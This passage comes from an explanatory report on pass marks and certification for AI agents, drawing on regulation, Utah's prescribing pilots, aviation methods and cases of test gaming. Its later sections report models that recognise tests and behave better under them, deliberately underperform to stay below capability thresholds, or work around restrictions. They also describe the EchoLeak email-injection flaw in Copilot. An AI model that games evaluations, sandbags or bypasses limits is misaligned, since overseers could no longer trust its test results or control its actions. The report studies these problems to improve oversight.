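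Loss reflects better methods as well as larger computers. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it was a much better basis than compute, though perhaps still not the right one. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make an agent far more capable without changing its score. Companies would also have to agree on the sample of text, since the same model scores differently on news articles and computer code.

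### Deaths and dollars

The American laws use numerical levels of harm to define which dangers a company must consider, but they don't limit how probable those dangers may be. OpenAI's framework has the same kind of definition.

| Source | Compute line | Harm that counts as catastrophic, critical or severe |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
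| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI's framework | None | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic's policy | None | No figure |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

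An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property would be far above California's threshold but below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems, and handles the statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also published a separate document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code (OpenAI, 2026).

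A complete risk threshold would also need a probability. For example, "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people" would be a complete threshold, even if it were hard to show that a company had met it. SB 53 instead lets large developers choose their own thresholds for recognising a catastrophic risk and requires them to publish those thresholds.

The state can then fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that writes "we will test every three months" can break the law by being three days late, as Anthropic once was under its own policy. It could almost eliminate that risk by writing "we will test as appropriate" instead. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as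 a violation.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU's code, and the Paris Call

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how a company should decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge the risk, include a safety margin, and hold back the model if it finds the risk unacceptable.

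The code therefore asks for most of what a certifiable threshold needs: a quantity, a value, a method and a consequence. But it lets each company choose the value, so two companies could set very different tiers for the same danger and both follow the code, unless the EU's AI Office, which receives their frameworks, objects. As with the UN's new rules for driverless cars, the reviewer has no agreed number to compare with the company's.

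In November 2026, Amodei, whose own company would have to comply, called for stronger legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. A legal speed limit would need a more exact measure of progress than the one Anthropic and METR had just struggled with.

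International agreements had not produced common thresholds either. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

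## Proposed pass marks for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The signatories of the Paris Call set no common limit, but several researchers have proposed pass marks for AI agents, and Utah has negotiated a requirement that an AI system for prescribing medicine must meet before deployment. The drone committees could trace many of their figures to simulations or controllers' existing practice, whereas the figures for agents come from a software platform's settings, convention and an applicant's proposal.

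### 95%, 0.1% and five minimum scores

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate for agents in industries such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The operator first specifies what the agent may do. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction and file a report, but may not approve a loan. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules, and an AI model judges how the agent handles them. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios may start work. If it passes between 80% and 95%, an authorised person has to approve it, and below 80% the system blocks it.

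Tuan and Sanyal present the two figures as settings of a platform called FAOS and do not derive them from an acceptable amount of harm. In one of their cases, a Vietnamese bank tried out a screening agent on new customers without relying on its answers. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. If these had been 29 test scenarios, the agent would have scored 93%, and a manager could have approved it. With 38 correct answers and the same two misses, it would have scored 95% and started work automatically. A single pass rate counts a missed sanctions match the same as a miscalculated business figure.

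The tests are also incomplete. In a pilot study, the method's sets of 30 scenarios covered an average of 48% of the legal requirements on a checklist, although the design calls for 95%. An agent could pass every scenario and still break rules that none of them tested. With so few scenarios, luck also affects the score. An agent that fails one scenario in ten on average would still get at least 29 out of 30 right about 18% of the time.

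*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, avoids the averaging problem by limiting the worst failures separately. It suggests that fewer than 0.1% of test runs in high-risk scenarios should end in catastrophe, and that agents should almost never break hard rules such as permissions. Developers would then make the agent as useful as possible within those limits. The survey calls the 0.1% limit a "rule of thumb" that many teams adopt. Some aviation standards also began as custom, including the radar distances for which Thompson could find no analysis. But controllers had used those distances for decades, and agents have no comparable record.

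Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes minimum scores, from 0 to 100, on five dimensions:

- **Risk:** the probability and severity of harm.
- **Alignment:** how well the system's behaviour fits people's goals and the rules.
- **Externality:** the size of its effects on third parties.
- **Control:** how reliably people can stop or override it.
- **Auditability:** how complete its records are.

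A high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also reach the minimum. For example, if testers try to stop an agent 100 times and succeed 98 times, the lower end is about 93%, so the agent would fall short of a 95% minimum.

Saparning provides a way to combine scores but leaves the minimum scores to each jurisdiction. Its definitions also need work. Taken literally, they would give a more dangerous system a higher risk score and let it pass more easily, so the risk scale presumably has to be reversed.

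The companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes "validated deployment" among its ten principles. Under this principle, release criteria should depend on how independently an agent acts, how sensitive its work is and what it can do. The report recommends that organisations deploying agents choose suitable criteria and that outside evaluators check whether the agents meet them. This is reasonable advice for a field in which, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, testing has few established practices. However, because the report sets no numerical values, two hospitals could follow it and set very different limits for the same agent.

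Developers' published failure rates, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, could provide starting values for pass marks, but they depend on the test's difficulty. Tuan and Sanyal cite a test of 16 agents in 349 simulated environments in which none scored above 60% for safety. A 95% pass mark would have blocked all of them, though the same agents might have passed an easier test.

### Utah's first 100 patients

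On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photographs of their face and provide basic health information, and the system chooses from a fixed set of approved treatments. It doesn't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

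1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. The system then issues prescriptions by itself, and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. Finally, a doctor reviews a weekly sample.

The second stage covers 500 patients. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, describes them in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* as roughly the next 500 after the first 100, and says oversight will become less rigorous after that.

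The gate was negotiated. Utah's AI office can adjust how a rule applies to a product for a limited period, but it has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The parties to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) are the office, the state's licensing division and the company. The agreement incorporates the company's proposal and safety protocol, so the company helped write the terms of its own gate. Practising physicians, dermatologists and state officials reviewed the design before approval. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement, and patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the state has not waived.

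In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Members of the board took part in developing the Nolla pilot.

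Fadul calls the first 100 patients "really critically important". If none of them received a harmful prescription, the 3/*n* bound would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system harms fewer than about 3% of patients. A system that makes a harmful choice for one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of making none in the first 100. With 500 patients, the bound falls to 0.6%, but the chance of seeing no harmful choice from that system is still 61%.

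The gate also needs a definition of a clean case. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, doctors would disagree with about four of the first 100, and the chance that they would agree with all 100 is less than 2%. Many of these disagreements may be harmless, since two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams. Somebody still has to decide which ones count as errors, and how many errors would keep Nolla in the first stage. Neither ASCO AI in Oncology nor KSL reports a rule for this, or a reason for choosing 100 and 500.

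It is reasonable to accept weak evidence in this case because the wrong acne cream rarely does lasting damage, the system can't invent a treatment, and patients check in every week. Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. If none of those contained a harmful choice, the bound would be about 0.03%, though the company ran the tests itself. The gate also uses real patients in the order they enrol, so nobody has to argue that a simulation resembles real use.

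The Doctronic gate is stricter in one respect, because it tests each class of drug separately. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each class. A clean run would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate for that class, so good results in one class can't make up for bad results in another. Doctors then check a random sample of about 10% of later renewals. If one renewal in 1,000 is wrong, the sample will include a wrong one about once every 10,000 renewals.

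Utah may not have the authority to decide. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### A hypothetical risk ratio for a coding agent

Utah could test its system on patients because mistakes with acne cream are usually minor. A coding agent can destroy years of work in one command, so most of its testing has to happen in simulation, as it did for drones. The hypothetical example below applies the aviation method to a coding agent, and all its counts are invented.

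| Part | Drone | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Near mid-air collision, as a stand-in for collision | Irreversible loss of data that the user wanted to keep |
| Earlier warning event | Loss of well clear | An irreversible action outside the agent's permissions |
| Situations | Encounters generated from radar records | 10,000 risky jobs sampled from records of real use |
| Comparison | The same encounters with no avoiding action | The same jobs with the safeguards switched off |

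One safeguard is a program that checks each command against the agent's permissions. The other is a rule that the agent must ask before permanently deleting anything. If the agent permanently deletes a folder that is unrelated to its job and holds only temporary files, the tester records a warning event but no harm.

Permissions have to describe what the job requires rather than what the computer allows. The agent that deleted Matt Shumer's files had full access to his Mac, so under a definition based on access, the deletion would not have counted as a warning event. Aviation doesn't have this problem, because two aircraft in a near mid-air collision are always well inside the "well clear" boundary. For a coding agent, every harmful action counts as a warning event only if someone writes the permissions narrowly enough.

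The sampled jobs could easily lead to data loss. In one, the user asks for more space on a full disk. In another, a script contains the wrong folder name. The tester rebuilds each job on an isolated copy of a computer and runs it once with the safeguards and once without. Choosing risky jobs makes failures common enough to count. Engineers started their TCAS simulations with the aircraft already in conflict for the same reason.

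| Result in 10,000 jobs | Safeguards off | Safeguards on | Risk ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions outside permissions | 400 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Irreversible losses of data | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.71 |

Suppose the certifier borrows ASTM's limits for small drones, 0.50 for the warning event and 0.30 for the harm. The agent easily meets the warning limit. Its ratio for data loss is above 0.30, but the range extends below that limit, so the result is inconclusive. With ten times as many jobs and the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 0.33 and 0.48, and the agent would clearly fail. Warning events are useful because they are frequent enough to measure precisely with far fewer jobs.

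Counting warning events can't replace counting harm, though. The share of warning events that led to data loss rose from 10% with the safeguards off to 20% with them on, because the safeguards mostly stopped harmless breaches. This could happen if the checking program recognises a direct command to delete a file but misses a script that deletes files as a side effect.

Neither ratio gives the number of users who would lose data. If one real job in 500 is as risky as those in the sample, the agent would destroy data in about 3 jobs per million (0.16% ÷ 500). At 2 million jobs a day, about six users would lose data every day, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is acceptable. The frequency of dangerous encounters was hard to measure for aircraft, but a company that records its agents' jobs could estimate how often risky jobs occur from a random sample.

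The denominator is a bigger problem than in aviation, because the developer also makes the version without safeguards. Suppose a more careful model loses data in 10 jobs without safeguards and in 6 with them. Its ratio is 0.60, which is worse than 0.40, although it loses data in fewer jobs. A developer could also improve the ratio by making the version without safeguards lose data more often. The certifier can avoid both problems by comparing every agent with the same reference agent. If the reference agent loses data in 40 jobs, the careful model's ratio is 6 ÷ 40, or 0.15.

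### Minor breaches and unnoticed failures

Counting warning events also includes breaches that do little damage. Suppose an agent assigned to collect information from a public website works around a restriction instead of stopping, and in the process submits a form with false information, which the website's staff later discard. A gate that counted irreversible actions outside the agent's permissions would record the submission, because the agent can't take it back, even though a gate that counted only serious harm would not.

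Qi and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of jobs that end in catastrophe and the share of steps that break a hard rule because, they say, failures often begin with a tool the agent uses partway through a job.

Minor breaches are easy to miss, and a measured failure rate includes only the failures that somebody notices. If monitoring catches half of an agent's unauthorised actions, the true rate is twice the measured one. In the coding example, comparing all the files before and after a job would reveal a deletion but not a form sent to a website, so the tester would also have to record everything the agent sends.

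Testers can avoid harming outsiders by cutting the agent off from the internet, but this makes the tests less realistic. ASSURE made a similar compromise when it kept its aircraft about 500 feet apart in height. For agents, Qi and colleagues recommend testing first in an isolated environment and then in "shadow mode", where the agent works on real inputs but the system blocks its actions from taking effect. However, an agent that can't actually submit a form never receives the website's reply, so the later steps of a long job remain untested.

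### Sampling without radar records or fixed physics

Lincoln Laboratory could build its encounter model because a few numbers, such as position, speed and rate of turn, describe most of what matters about two aircraft. No short list of numbers can summarise the instructions, files, tools and websites involved in a coding job. Physics also limits what an aircraft can do next. An aircraft 3 miles away can't arrive in one second, but an agent can read a file and then erase a database with its next command.

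Companies' logs are the best available substitute for radar records. They can record the commands an agent ran, in order, often in more detail than radar gives about a flight. OpenAI already re-runs a sample of past conversations with new models, so sampling from real use is practical. A regulator could require each company to supply a random sample of agent jobs, with private details removed, and have an outside laboratory build the test from it.

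Logs cover only the jobs people gave to earlier agents. When a new model can manage a company's servers for a week, users will give it jobs that are missing from last year's records. The encounter model of 2011 had a similar gap because it contained no drones, and engineers later added simulated drone missions. Testers can add invented jobs in the same way. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) starts with a register that links each of an agent's abilities to the harm it could cause, then turns those risks into test scenarios. This method finds dangers that have not happened yet but can't show how common they will be, so testers shouldn't combine results from invented and sampled jobs into one failure rate.

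An agent's choices also affect which situations it meets. A cautious agent makes a backup first, so its later mistakes are reversible. A test should therefore start from the user's request and let the agent work through the whole job, rather than presenting it with a dangerous command it might never have reached.

### Attackers who search for failures

An AI agent that reads emails and websites will meet text from people who want to misuse it, whereas other aircraft are not trying to hit a drone. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed it. Such an email may be extremely rare in a random sample, but once an attacker finds one that works, they can send it to thousands of people. The average failure rate in ordinary use is therefore almost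 useless for estimating this risk.

The natural response is to set a separate limit for attacks. The certifier could replace sampling with a test that gives skilled testers a fixed amount of time and access, and fail the agent if they make it destroy data. Qi and colleagues recommend documenting what the attackers know, which tools they can use and what counts as success, which would make results from different laboratories easier to compare. But the result depends on the testers' skill and goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues cite US government work showing that defences which hold against known attacks can fail against new ones.

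Restricting what the agent can do is often more reliable. If the agent has no way to change the system that holds the backups, a malicious email can't cause it to delete them. A certifier can check that restriction directly, without estimating a probability. Restrictions don't help when the agent's job requires dangerous powers, as managing the backups would.

### Updates and changes after approval

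An aircraft certificate can last for years because aircraft designs change slowly. Developers may change an AI agent's model, instructions or tools every few weeks, and Tuan and Sanyal would cancel the agent's certificate whenever its model, its code or the description of the industry's rules changes. Applied strictly, this rule would leave many agents uncertified much of the time.

However, simulated jobs are much cheaper to repeat than flights. At a hypothetical $1 per job, repeating the 10,000-job test would cost $10,000, and the jobs could run at the same time. Small changes could need only a shorter test, followed by release to a few users. Each full test would need fresh jobs, and the certifier would have to count every attempt, since a developer who can repeat a test until the agent passes may succeed by luck.

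An agent can also change without an update, because it may store information from one job and use it in the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. They describe a service from Tencent Cloud that runs each session separately and clears the memory afterwards. This keeps the agent closer to the version that passed, but it can't remember users' projects from one session to the next. If users want to keep the memory, the test should include agents that already have months of stored memory.

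### Many copies and teams of agents

Copies of the same AI model often make the same mistake on the same day, while human pilots usually don't. Suppose an agent completes 1 million jobs a day and destroys data in one job in 10,000 on average. If the failures are independent, about 100 users lose data each day. But the same average could come from one fault that occurs once a year and affects about 36,500 users in a single day, which could overwhelm the people who recover lost files.

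Aviation has some experience with shared faults, because many airliners run the same TCAS software. Gradual release limits the damage when an update causes the fault. If 1% of users receive the new version first, the bad day affects about 365 of them, and the developer can withdraw it. This doesn't help when something outside the agent triggers the fault, such as a change to a programming tool that all the copies use. A certifier could therefore also limit how many similar failures can occur in one day before the developer must stop the agent. One advantage copies have over pilots is that they can all receive a correction within hours after the developer fixes a fault.

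Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, even without an attacker. For example, one agent's error can grow as others build on it. Bengio and colleagues advise organisations that deploy agents to test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own evaluation.

Agents in a team might also check less carefully if each relies on the others to catch mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent working alone misses 20% of dangerous commands. Three agents that check independently, and just as carefully, would all miss the same command 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. But if each misses 60% when working in the team, all three would miss it 0.6³ of the time, or about 22%. The team would then be slightly less safe than one agent, even though every member had passed the test.

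The certificate should therefore cover the whole team, including how its members divide the work. Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. A certifier could make one of these two arrangements a condition of approval and require a new test if the operator changes it. Teams that form during a job, or that include agents from several companies, are harder to cover because nobody knows the members in advance. Bengio and colleagues note that commercial secrecy can also hinder testing different companies' agents together.

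### Choosing a human baseline for agents

ASSURE could measure how often pilots saw other aircraft, but no agreed figure exists for how often a competent programmer irreversibly destroys data. That rate would depend on the programmer's experience, the deadline and whether the employer keeps backups.

Researchers could measure the human rate by having 100 programmers each do 100 of the 10,000 sampled jobs on the same isolated computers. If the programmers destroyed data in 8 jobs, the agent in the example, with 16 losses, would have twice the human rate, although counts this small leave a wide margin of error. ASSURE's experience suggests deciding in advance which programmers to test and how much time to give them. The comparison would not account for speed. An agent that destroys data at the same rate per job as a programmer, but does a hundred times as many jobs, will destroy a hundred times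 as much data.

Regulators could instead require each new agent to do at least as well as one they had already approved. ICAO accepts this kind of comparison for small changes in aviation. This approach avoids arguments about human skill, but somebody still has to justify approving the first agent.

Nolla's 96% has the same problem, even though Utah has doctors to compare the system with. Agreement of 96% would be very good if two dermatologists working separately choose the same treatment for 90% of these patients, but poor if they agree on 99%. Doctors may also be more likely to agree with the system if they see its recommendation before deciding. A fairer test would have two doctors and the system each choose independently for the same patients.

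## How tests and limits are gamed, from diesel cars to AI models, 2015 to 2026

A pass mark gives developers a reason to aim at the score, and the score may then stop measuring what the regulator cares about. This is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that, in monetary policy, a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control.

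A company can get a better result without a better product in three ways:

- It can change the system to suit the test.
- It can choose which test to take or which result to report.
- It can get the limit redefined.

### Volkswagen's test software

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the car meets the emission limits. In the official test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

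Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable equipment to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. The limit for nitrogen oxides, a harmful group of pollutants, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. Two of the cars had passed the official test in California's laboratory, emitting about 50% and 64% less than the limit. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. Cold engines usually pollute more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the gap.

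The third car stayed at or below the limit everywhere except on a hilly route. It used the same type of exhaust treatment as one of the high emitters, so the technology could meet the limit in much ordinary driving. Thompson and colleagues suggested innocent explanations for the difference, such as an undersized catalyst, and warned against generalising from three cars.

The two high emitters were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of installing software that detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The software's signals included the position of the steering wheel, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen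 Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were involved and that emissions in normal driving reached up to 40 times the limit. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims.

The EPA's limit had all five parts of a certifiable threshold, but it failed because the test conditions were predictable. A fixed schedule lets any laboratory repeat a test and compare cars fairly, but it also lets software recognise when a car is being tested.

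### Europe's road test and the factor of 2.1

The European Commission had started developing a road test in 2011, before the scandal, because diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. In the test, a driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic with portable emissions-measuring equipment on board. The route and the traffic vary, so manufacturers can't program the car for a fixed driving schedule.

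An unpredictable test can also be unfair, since a driver could make almost any car fail by accelerating hard up a mountain. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) therefore excludes extreme trips, such as those that climb more than 1,200 metres per 100 kilometres or are driven too aggressively or too gently.

The same regulation set the limit for the road test by multiplying the existing legal limit, 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars, by a "conformity factor":

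road limit = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The factor began at 2.1, so a car could emit 168 mg/km on the road and still pass. The Commission justified this by saying that portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment and that manufacturers needed time to adapt. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reports that the extra time followed industry lobbying.

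| Stage | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesel cars |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional value, set in 2016 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| Final value, set in 2016 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km |
| Later revision | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| Euro 6e standard, from September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The factor of 2.1 allowed emissions up to 88 mg/km above the legal limit. Judging by the Commission's own final value, 40 mg/km of that covered measurement error, and the other 48 mg/km was a temporary concession to give manufacturers more time.

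Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court because the factor prevented them from restricting cars that had passed the road test but exceeded 80 mg/km, and they won in 2018. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018), the judges held that the 80 mg/km limit was an essential part of the law, which the Commission had no power to change. They added that with such large factors nobody could tell whether a car met the limit. For example, a car that measures 110 mg/km on equipment with an error of at most 10% emits at least 100 mg/km, which is over the legal limit, but it still passes if the test threshold is 120 mg/km.

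The Commission responded by proposing a law with the same factors, according to EU Monitor. The European Parliament wanted to end them by 30 September 2022, according to a note from the Council of the European Union. The bargaining had thus moved from a technical committee to elected legislators. The Commission, Germany and Hungary also appealed against the judgment. An adviser to the EU's highest court agreed with the cities, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate Court Advocate General confirms that European Commission illegally modified emission limits*, but the court dismissed the cities' case in January 2022. It held that the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to challenge it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022). The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to raise the limit.

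Better measurements reduced the conformity factor more than the litigation did. The Commission's research centre reviewed more than 550 tests of portable equipment and concluded that the error margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. After a further review in 2021, the EU cut it to 0.10. DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* notes that the new rules also call it an error margin instead of a conformity factor, which makes it harder to use as a concession.

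The road test was an improvement even with the generous factor. The cleaner of the two Volkswagens emitted about 215 mg/km on its best route, 5 times the American limit, and would have exceeded even the transitional limit of 168 mg/km. According to DieselNet's guide *EU*, the road test forced manufacturers to fit more robust emission controls. A lenient limit on a realistic test can therefore achieve more than a strict limit on a test that software can recognise.

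### The best of 27 versions

An AI company can raise its published score without changing its product by taking a test many times and reporting the best result. Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It calculates each model's score from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. Companies don't need a particular score to release a model, but high scores attract publicity and customers.

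*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

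Choosing the best result raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

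The identical copies' scores had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% ranges, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest of 27 identical copies would on average score about 2 standard errors above the true value, a gain of more than 20 points from luck alone. The gain is larger if the versions really differ, but Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

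Singh and colleagues also give an example of changing a system to suit a test. They trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies whose models appear more often on Chatbot Arena collect more of this data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total.

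Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the estimates of who received how much data. It matters less for the experiment with identical copies, which anyone with access to the site could repeat.

### Passing by doing nothing

A badly built test can reward the wrong behaviour even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, looked for such faults in ten popular tests of AI agents. Seven had tasks that an agent could complete without the intended skill, and seven had scoring that could misjudge whether a task had been completed.

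The τ-bench test includes requests that an airline's agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned an empty answer to everything passed 38% of the airline tasks, because doing nothing counted as refusing. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work. KernelBench overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points because it checked their programs on too narrow a range of inputs.

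Safety tests are especially vulnerable to the first of these problems. An agent that does nothing never deletes a file without permission, so it would have a perfect record on the coding test in the previous section. A gate for agents therefore needs a minimum for useful work as well as a maximum for harm. An easy way to find such faults is to run a do-nothing agent through every test before the test is used. Zhu and colleagues also recommend keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them and checking that every task has a solution. When they applied their checklist to a cybersecurity test that was still in development, it reduced the overstatement of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

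*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends this work by treating an evaluation as three layers whose errors compound. For example, if each layer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about 73% of the time. According to the paper, the figure may be lower when one company's models do several of the jobs in the evaluation, since they may share biases.

The two papers also disagree about how many of the top 50 positions on the programming test SWE-bench Verified were wrong. Zhu and colleagues report that better checks showed 24% to be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* gives 41% for that test and 24.4% for a related one, SWE-bench Lite, so one of the papers has probably swapped the numbers. Either error rate would be too high for a test that decides which agents may be sold.

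### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen designed its software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test tasks often look different from real work.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.4, so the results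 do not cover GPT-5.6.

These scores probably overstate how often models notice tests by themselves, because the researchers asked them directly. But the method also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The choice of questions affects the results too, since using a fixed set could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study.

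A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that recognition and behaviour can diverge considerably in openly available models. But some evidence links the two. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which reasoning about being tested could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

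The problem for a certifier is what the score then means. Suppose an agent destroys data in 1% of jobs that it takes to be real and in 0.1% of jobs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test jobs, the measured failure rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

In real use the rate would be 1%, more than three times the 0.28% measured in the tests. Running ten times as many test jobs would only make that 0.28% estimate more precise.

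A test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it concludes that nothing there has consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which could keep it below a capability threshold and spare its developer from adding safeguards. They recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Readers could then judge how far to trust a score, though they still wouldn't know what the correct score was.

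### Five attempts at a 95% pass mark

Luck matters for pass marks as well as leaderboards. Suppose an agent has to pass at least 95 of 100 test scenarios, as under the 95% gate that Tuan and Sanyal propose, and its true pass rate is 93%. It should fail, but it gets through if it happens to make five mistakes or fewer. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of this is

Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(100, k) × 0.07ᵏ × 0.93¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.29

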